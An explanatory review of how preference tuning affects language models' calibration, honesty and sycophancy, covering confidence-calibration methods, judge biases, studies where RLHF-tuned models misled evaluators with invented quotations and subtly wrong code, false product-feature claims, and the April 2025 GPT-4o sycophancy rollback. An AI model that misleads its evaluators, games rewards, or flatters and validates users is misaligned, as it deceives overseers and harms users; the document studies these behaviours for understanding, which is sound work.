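The first, PPO-M, gives the reward model extra training on four versions of each pair: the better answer with high and low confidence, and the worse answer with high and low confidence. Training minimizes this loss, where R is the reward model's score:

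loss = −log logistic(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) − log logistic(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high))

The loss falls when the reward model scores high confidence above low confidence for better answers and does the reverse for worse ones. The chat model then trains against the corrected reward model.

The second remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the confidence statement, scores the rest of the answer, and compares that score r with a running average of recent scores:

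adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the running average is 0, an answer that scores 1 receives 1.8 at 90% confidence and 0.2 at 10%. An answer that scores −1 receives −1.8 and −0.2, respectively.

Neither method uses an answer key. Both train the chat model to express confidence in answers that the reward model scores highly, even if they are false. PPO-C also gives the model no incentive to report intermediate confidence. Its adjustment is linear in s, so the model's expected reward is highest when it reports full confidence in answers with an above-average expected score and no confidence in those with a below-average one.

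### Calibration error and chat scores

Leng and colleagues applied both methods to models based on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In the table, calibration error is averaged over six question sets that the models answered without writing out their reasoning. MT-Bench grades run from 1 to 10, and Arena-Hard scores are win rates in percent.

| Model and training | Average ECE | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
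| Llama, imitation only | 0.43 | 7.34 | 10.0 |
| Llama, standard PPO | 0.41 | 8.00 | 14.6 |
| Llama, PPO-M | 0.37 | 8.05 | 14.1 |
| Llama, PPO-C | 0.33 | 7.87 | 13.7 |
| Mistral, imitation only | 0.40 | 7.65 | 9.2 |
| Mistral, standard PPO | 0.40 | 7.84 | 10.5 |
| Mistral, PPO-M | 0.33 | 7.95 | 9.9 |
| Mistral, PPO-C | 0.35 | 7.92 | 11.4 |

Both remedies reduced calibration error and kept chat scores close to those of standard PPO. With 500 prompts, an Arena-Hard win rate near 14% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the differences among the three tuned versions of each model could easily be due to chance.

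The table gives much weaker support to Leng and colleagues' claim that standard PPO makes calibration worse. The Llama model's calibration error fell on four of the six sets, probably because its accuracy rose. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4% after PPO. If the model was overconfident throughout, the published errors imply that its average confidence rose by only about one point, from 93% to 94%.

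The imitation-trained Llama model was also badly overconfident before any preference tuning. When it answered grade-school math problems from GSM8K without reasoning, it got 12% right, but its stated confidence averaged about 98%. After PPO-C, it got 10% right and its stated confidence was still about 91%.

Some of the improvements are less useful than they look. PPO-M reduced the Mistral model's calibration error on science questions to 0.011, which is nearly perfect. But the AUROC was 0.509, so the model's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The model got 89% of the questions right and had mostly learned to report confidence close to that figure.

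A version of PPO-M for DPO gave the clearest result. Leng and colleagues started with a Mistral model already tuned with DPO, then trained two copies on the same extra data, one with the confidence correction and one without. Average calibration error fell from 0.40 to 0.26 with the correction and to 0.32 without it. Arena-Hard scores rose from 13.4 to 15.9 with the correction and to 14.3 without it.

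Xiao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using answer probabilities. They further trained four preference-tuned models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers. The table shows calibration error on other questions from the same sources, along with chat scores.

| Model | ECE | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu version | 0.195 → 0.024 | 21.4 → 22.6 | 44.6 → 45.0 |
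| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 → 0.038 | 2.6 → 2.6 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 → 0.054 | 24.2 → 22.9 | 19.4 → 19.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 → 0.065 | 26.0 → 26.8 | 18.9 → 18.3 |

Calibration error fell by 65% to 88%, while no chat score moved by more than 1.3 points. Calibration also improved on a science exam that the extra training didn't cover. Vicuna was even better calibrated on that exam with temperature scaling, an older technique that makes a model's probabilities less extreme without changing which answer it picks.

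When Xiao and colleagues also trained the Llama model on the text of the questions to improve its accuracy, accuracy rose from 62% to 83%, but calibration error was 0.090 instead of 0.024. In their theory, perfect calibration is possible only up to a certain level of accuracy, which depends on the model's design and training methods. Optimizing for calibration alone pushed a model toward giving all four options equal probability, which is almost perfectly calibrated but right only 25% of the time.

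Together, the two studies are good evidence that better calibration doesn't have to lower a chat score. But most chat prompts don't ask for a confidence score, and judge models don't receive the probabilities behind an answer. The models in these studies could therefore improve on both calibration and chat score without sounding less certain in ordinary conversation. The chat score is more likely to fall when a model expresses its doubts in its answers, where graders can react to them.

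### How people grade assertive answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an assertive tone hides mistakes from people. They gave five models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. The tasks were summarizing news articles, writing product descriptions and giving how-to advice. Crowd workers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked errors in the answers. The researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves.

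| Tone | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones, the reverse of the researchers' ranking. In the assertive answers, they reported errors at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate. Hosking and colleagues think the cautious answers contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

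The researchers' sample was small. Their percentages match 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 normal ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so the differences in actual accuracy between tones are uncertain. The researchers also knew what they were testing. Still, the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for sampling error to explain.

Separate groups of raters scored the answers for assertiveness and for overall quality, and the two scores correlated at 0.68. Some of that correlation may be justified, since a better answer can warrant a firmer tone. But a reward model trained on such scores would learn to score assertive answers higher whether or not the tone is warranted. The danger is greater if tuning also makes a model better at defending wrong answers, as researchers have since found when training models on human approval.

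### How judge models grade hedged answers

Judge models can penalize expressions of doubt even when they are given the correct answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a test with 2,000 answers to factual questions. GPT-4o added a phrase expressing certainty or uncertainty to each answer without changing its content, and people checked the results. Five judge models then compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it correct or incorrect. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4's correct answers that each judge accepted.

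| Judge | No added phrase | Certainty added | Uncertainty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 |

GPT-4o rejected about a quarter of the correct answers when they contained a hedge, while GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more with a hedge than without one. Most judges also preferred plain statements to ones that expressed certainty, so their bias was mainly against doubt.

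Nine people did the same task on 100 answers, three for each version. They were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers, 87.3% on answers with added certainty and 87.0% on answers with added doubt. This doesn't contradict Hosking and colleagues' results, because these people, unlike visitors to the Arena, had a reference answer and could ignore the tone.

The penalty for hedging was much larger when a judge compared two answers without a reference. Llama 3 70B chose GPT-4o's answers over GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers. That drop is equivalent to losing about 270 points on the Arena's rating scale. The same judge had accepted 91.8% of hedged correct answers when it had a reference.

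However, these hedges were unrelated to how likely an answer was to be wrong. One example answer gives 53 as the first prime number after 50 but begins with "I'm not sure". Many people would prefer the same answer without the pointless doubt. A fairer test would add hedges only where the model was likely to be wrong, then check whether judges still penalized them.

A grader without an answer key also has some reason to treat a hedge as a warning. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged ones 40.2%. But hedging predicted errors only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.56, and a grader who relied on it would miss most errors, because 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Of 471 answers to questions with missing information, only 5.7% first stated an assumption or noted the missing context.

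### Training models to report their confidence

Work in 2026 has increasingly focused on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Developers often train them with rewards for correct answers instead of rewards based on preferences. This removes the reward model's bias toward confidence, but *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that a reward for correctness doesn't indicate how confident a model should be. A lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model had good reason to believe.

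One remedy is to add a penalty that is lowest, on average, when the model's stated confidence matches its true chance of being right. The Brier score, a common choice, equals (s − c)², where s is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 70% minimizes its expected penalty.

With this penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Adding a point for each correct answer closes this loophole. A model that has probability p of being right and reports p as its confidence then earns p − p(1 − p), or p², on average, so its score rises with its accuracy.

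*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls sacrificing accuracy "confidence reward hacking" and shows that it can happen on practical datasets. The paper also gives conditions under which a reward encourages both accuracy and calibration.

A well-designed reward can still fail if the model always states nearly the same confidence. If it says 95% every time, it never tries 40% and can't learn that 40% would have earned a higher reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a preliminary stage, CalibSFT, that uses the model's repeated attempts at a question to teach it to state a wider range of values. For example, a model that succeeds in four attempts out of ten might learn to say 40%. CalibSFT improved calibration across 16 benchmarks. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*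 instead recommends reading confidence from the model directly, because stated numbers tend to cluster around a few values even after calibration training.

Imitation can also repair calibration, although earlier studies blamed it for some miscalibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) used three methods to train copies of Qwen3 4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, on the same data. Imitating correct answers gave an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy without fixing the underlying miscalibration. For the math and trivia tasks, the training answers were the model's own successful attempts. This may be why imitation helped, whereas imitating other writers' answers can teach a model to sound sure of facts it hasn't learned.

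Developers can also correct a tuned model's confidence without retraining it. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) presents a method that uses the original pre-trained model as a guide. The method leaves the tuned model's parameters unchanged, so it wouldn't make the model's wording more cautious.

### Guessing in late 2026

A model can also avoid unwarranted confidence by declining to answer, but most benchmarks discourage this. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that they typically give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with a 20% chance of being right raises the expected score. If benchmarks deducted one point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise it only when the chance of being right exceeded 50%.

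Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures guessing with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. The firm published these rates in October and November 2026.

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
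| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

A lower rate of guessing doesn't always mean fewer false answers. Suppose one model fails to answer 20 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on half of those, while another fails on 60 and guesses on a fifth. The second model's rate is lower, at 20% compared with 50%, but it gives 12 wrong answers and the first gives 10.

General ability is also a poor predictor of how often a model guesses. In the original *AA-Omniscience* (2025) results, MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b had high hallucination rates despite doing well on Artificial Analysis's index of overall intelligence. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that ranked lower on general tasks, did well on the test's combined measure of knowledge and reliability.

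Gemini 4 Carbon led the Arena in mid-November 2026, so a model can reach first place there without guessing on most of the questions it can't answer. But one model can't establish a general relationship between ratings and guessing. Even a full set of ranks couldn't show that preference tuning caused the differences, because leading models also differ in what they know, how much they reason before answering, and whether their developers trained them to admit ignorance. To isolate the effect of preference tuning, testers would need to run AA-Omniscience on the same model before and after that stage, but developers rarely release both versions of their leading models.

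## Models trained on approval that misled their evaluators

Human judges can also miss mistakes, even when they are asked whether an answer is correct rather than whether they like it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers from the same models before and after preference tuning. Given a few minutes per answer, people approved the tuned models' answers more often, although those answers were hardly more likely to be right. Critics have since found flaws in the training that probably enlarged the effect.

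### Two tasks with known answers

The first task used QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. For each question, the model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Groups of three to five readers, working without a time limit, had established the correct answers. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

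Wen and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, to imitate example answers, then tuned both with PPO. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on about 38,700 comparisons from the Arena.

The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how people check programs. People in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two people, while true correctness correlated with them at only 0.49.

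The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and ten engineering and computer science students. The readers had three minutes per question, while the students had ten and could run the programs on their own tests. The evaluators didn't know which version of the model had written an answer, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They rated their confidence that the answer was right at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Only ratings above 50% counted as approval, so a rating of 50%, or "unsure", counted as a rejection.

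### Approval without correctness

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first case, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The last column covers only the questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so it compares the two versions fairly but is not an estimate for all answers.

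An invented example, loosely based on the programming results, shows how approval can rise without any improvement. Each version of the model writes 100 programs and gets 40 right.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Right programs that people accept | 26 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| Wrong programs that people accept | 18 of 60 | 29 of 60 |
| Approval rate | 44% | 55% |
| Evaluators' error rate | 32% | 43% |

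A developer who saw only the approval rate would report an 11-point gain, but the whole gain comes from wrong programs that people now accept, so evaluators' errors also rise by 11 points.

The actual programming figures follow this pattern, with approval up 14.3 points and evaluators' errors up 14.4. If correctness stayed constant, nearly all of the added approval went to wrong programs. The result looks worse for the reading task with the first reward, where errors rose by 15.6 points and approval by only 6.0. This implies that out of every 100 answers, people accepted about 11 more wrong ones and 5 fewer right ones.

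The evaluators made more errors with the tuned model despite putting in at least as much effort. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and the students spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so the increase was not limited to a few easily misled people.

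Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and collected verdicts on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had with the flawed reward. This supports the view that the flawed reward caused the problem. On the reading task, though, the rise was also smaller because these models had no incentive to argue well. Their weak arguments left many evaluators unsure, which counted as rejection.

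### Changes in the arguments and the code

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the tuned version's was more plausible. In one example, it defended a wrong answer about the funding of open-access journals with made-up quotations full of economic statistics. An evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The untuned model often started by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which revealed that its argument was faulty. The tuned model's arguments were more consistent, and their reasoning errors were harder to spot.

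The tuned programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed the three to five tests evaluators typically ran. Its code had fewer functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators had trouble following the logic and relied on their tests. The model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes they looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. On one problem, the untuned program passed 58.3% of the official tests and the tuned one passed 26.8%. The evaluators nevertheless caught the error in the untuned program, which was neatly organized, and accepted the tuned one.

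Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector, adapted from a method that checks a model's internal activity for signs of bad behavior. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but the detector did little better than chance on the tuned programming model.

### The missing passages

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on these experiments and found serious problems in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). In the reading task, neither reward model received the passage, so neither could check an answer against it. The model being trained received only about the first 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check these shortened passages, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as lacking enough information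 to answer the question.

A model in that position can learn to argue persuasively but not to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had found. The tuned model also gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

They then gave both the reward model and the model in training the full passage. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, which they also had reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, the opposite of the original result.

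Accuracy stayed near chance with the new model and instructions when the passages were cut again. Chandna and colleagues say reward hacking had already disappeared at that point, because they define it as reward rising while accuracy falls. That definition excludes a model that becomes more persuasive while its accuracy stays flat, which is close to what Wen and colleagues reported.

The original researchers replied that they had limited the information by design. They argued that people in a hurry can't check a long article either, and that training software commonly cuts off long texts. They had neither instructed the models to deceive nor directly rewarded deception. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions these limits. They add that its first author cited earlier research with uninformed judges as a precedent, but those judges had other help, such as a tool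 for verifying quotations.

The reply is a reasonable defense of withholding the text from the reward model, which was meant to stand in for a hurried person. It is a much weaker defense of withholding it from the model in training, since a developer who wanted correct answers would let that model read the text. The reading results are best taken as showing what happens when neither the model nor whatever scores it can check the correct answer. They don't show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

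The criticism also applies to the programming results, though less strongly. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the 384-token limit on programs may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the human evaluation for either task, so nobody has tested whether people would still accept more wrong answers from a model trained on full passages. They think the underlying risk is real but the published effects are probably inflated.

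### False claims about products

A later experiment has the advantage that the model had the relevant facts. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated shop in which an assistant has information about the products' features and the shopper sees only their prices. The shopper asks for a particular feature. The researchers varied whether the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left this unspecified. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature, before and after RLHF for immediate user satisfaction.

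| Assistant's information | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After tuning, more than 80% of the model's answers got the highest satisfaction rating, far more than before. The model still claimed the feature less often when the product lacked it, so it had not lost the information, but it had mostly stopped saying when the feature was missing.

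These counts are better evidence than the paper's headline measure, the "Bullshit Index". The index compares a model's claims with its beliefs, which Liang and colleagues estimate from the probabilities it gives to multiple-choice answers:

index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability a model assigns to a statement and whether it claims the statement is true. An index near 1 means the model's claims have little to do with its beliefs. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF, but r also shrinks when a model says yes to almost everything. A model that says no only when it is nearly certain of bad news would get a high index, even though its claims still depend on its beliefs.

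The paper also has a table for two OpenAI models that lists a correlation of −0.48 beside an index of 0.952, but the formula gives 0.52 for that correlation. All six entries fit the formula if the correlations are ten times smaller, so this is probably a misprint and doesn't affect the shop results.

Liang and colleagues also had a judge model label answers for empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unsupported claims and statements that are true but misleading. All four became more common after RLHF. However, these labels are much harder to assign than deciding whether an assistant claimed that a television has a certain screen, and human raters barely agreed on them. Their agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the size of these increases means little.

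### Features that preference models overvalue

Unlike missing information, some faults are visible in the response itself. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and preference models (here, both reward models and judge models) respond to five such faults: extra length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement and vagueness.

To isolate a feature, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add more of it, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites and ignored the original, because any accidental changes from rewriting should affect both versions and leave the chosen feature as the main difference. Three people compared each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided. For vagueness, which was tested with questions about language research, the three raters were the researchers themselves.

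Four reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. Most people preferred the shorter answer when the extra words added little, which bears on the dispute over whether length is a bias or a sign of useful content. The reward models chose the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, and people chose it 20.9% of the time. The models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs, whereas a model that always picked the plain version would have disagreed on only 21%.

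The reward models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. The judge models differed from people on flattering agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the more agreeable answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models preferred it less often than people did.

Some of the reward models' preference for jargon may come from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that data, when only one answer contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. Jargon in ordinary answers may accompany real expertise, and a reward model can learn to reward the jargon itself.

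Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct this by retraining the reward models. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o add it to the answer raters had rejected, and trained the model to keep preferring the answer raters had chosen. They used 500 to 1,000 of these examples per feature, and added some ordinary pairs for lists and jargon. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals for disagreement.

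| Feature | Preference for the feature | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Flattering agreement | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the models' overall scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon were clearly larger than chance would produce. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't tune a chat model with the corrected rewards, so we don't know whether its answers would have become plainer or more specific.

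The result for flattering agreement also shows a limit of using people's preferences as the standard. Retraining reduced the reward models' preference for flattery, and the study counts this as slightly worse because people liked the flattering version about half the time. For a developer concerned with honesty, a reward model that favors flattery less than users do may be an improvement.

Replacing a judge model with a person would therefore help with padding and jargon, which people recognize and dislike, but much less with false claims the person can't check. The readers in the first experiment had the whole passage and were paid to be right, but three minutes was too little time to check a well-made argument against 5,000 tokens of text. Arena visitors usually have no reference text and aren't paid to look for one. Asking such raters about honesty instead of preference wouldn't be enough,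 because they would also need time, sources or thorough tests to answer. When Wen and colleagues based the reward on thorough tests, the programs became more correct.

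## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Its training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People in a small trial liked the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off.

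OpenAI first explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29. The company said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called this account "relatively thin". OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on May 2 and describes the training and the tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's investigation for The New York Times, *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

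### A reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down

OpenAI trains each ChatGPT update partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals. These signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and included more recent data.

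Users rate one answer at a time with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, usually before they can find out whether the advice was good. OpenAI considers the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but acknowledges that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested alone, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

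An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a candid answer about a business plan scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If training uses a weighted average of the two signals, the candid answer scores higher as long as user approval has less than a third of the weight. A change that gives approval a weight of 0.2 leaves the candid answer ahead, 0.74 to 0.66. A second change of the same size raises the weight to 0.4 and puts the flattering answer ahead, 0.72 to 0.68.

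OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the new signal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that the company's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. So user approval probably contributed, but we don't know how much of the change came from the thumbs data alone.

### Test results before release

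OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the update and narrowed them down before trying a few on users. They chose a version known internally as HH.

| Test | Who or what judged | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations of math, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Not disclosed | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Not disclosed | Good enough to make the shortlist |
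| A/B test | A small number of ChatGPT users | Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily |
| Hands-on testing | OpenAI's own experts | Some felt the behavior was slightly off |

In an A/B test, some users get the new version while others keep the old one. OpenAI compares their thumbs ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they use ChatGPT. The company says it had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on its testers' subjective doubts. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

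OpenAI doesn't say in either of its accounts whether judge models scored any of the offline evaluations. A language model could plausibly have graded the ones for chat performance and personality. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company used language models to grade safety tests later that year, but that doesn't establish what it did in April. The episode provides good evidence about relying on users' preferences but little about judge-scored chat benchmarks.

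The accounts differ on how clearly the experts warned of sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag it and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in the version, called HH. A team member said that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users with over-the-top language.

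These impressions were the closest thing to a human safety judgment in the process, though the testers were assessing the model's general behavior. OpenAI did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before release. Its mandatory safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, with some questions on topics such as suicide and health. Most of them therefore did not cover users who want encouragement for a reckless plan but have no malicious intent.

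### Release and rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, the company had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that ChatGPT had called them "divine and chosen".

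The second example shows most clearly why sycophancy is a safety matter. The same tendency that produces mostly silly flattery about a café can encourage someone to keep starving themselves. OpenAI said that the update had also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, raising concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior.

People in the trial liked HH, but many of the most vocal users hated it as soon as it came out. Flattery may please people at first and irritate them once they notice it in every conversation, and a short trial could miss that change. The backlash shows that the trial's averages hid a strong objection, but not that most users disliked the update, because people who complain in public aren't a random sample.

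The rollback removed only part of the problem, because the version OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to this version, called GG and dating from late March, to keep its gains in math, science and coding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too "sycophant-y and annoying".

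The Times investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. HH was available for only about four days, so it can't account for problems that continued through the spring and summer. The cases show how serious the harm can be when a chatbot validates a vulnerable person, but without a comparison group they can't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis.

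Daily return, one of the measures that favored HH, is also a doubtful sign of benefit. OpenAI and MIT had followed 981 ChatGPT users for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use it more, but a company that counts every return as a success can't tell them apart from people the chatbot is helping.

### Experiments on sycophantic advice

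Controlled experiments have since tested whether people prefer sycophantic advice and how it affects them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported two experiments with 1,604 people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In 2026 they published an expanded version in *Science* that added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people.

The researchers first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. They also endorsed 47% of a set of potentially harmful actions, such as lying or forging a signature. The GPT-4o version tested dated from November 2024, so the tendency existed well before the April update.

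The 47% figure is the share of endorsements among answers that took a clear position. GPT-4o acted as the judge model, labeling each answer as endorsing the action, rejecting it or doing neither clearly. The researchers excluded the unclear answers because people and the judge didn't agree reliably on them, which left about 1,400 of 6,560 answers for a typical model.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from Reddit. The community had judged all four writers to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken their side. Each participant read either GPT-4o's supportive reply or one that agreed with the community. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

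In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" (the sycophantic version) or as the opposite. The table shows how much higher or lower average ratings were with the sycophantic version, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Participants' rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
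|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. In the live chat, the 95% interval was −0.75 to −0.22 for the difference in willingness to make amends and 0.27 to 0.66 for the difference in quality. Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more, both to be competent and to be honest and well-meaning. When they wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict, 50% apologized or admitted fault after sycophantic advice, compared with 75% after non-sycophantic advice.

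People who were told the advice came from an AI rated it lower than the same advice attributed to a person, but it affected their judgment about as much. Some praised the sycophantic model for being objective or unbiased.

The experiments with imagined conflicts give the stronger evidence of harm, because there was an outside verdict that the person had behaved badly. The live chat is closer to real use but harder to interpret, because nobody had established who was right in those conflicts and the comparison model was instructed to disapprove of whatever the user had done. Some of the difference may come from that model making people feel worse about reasonable behavior.

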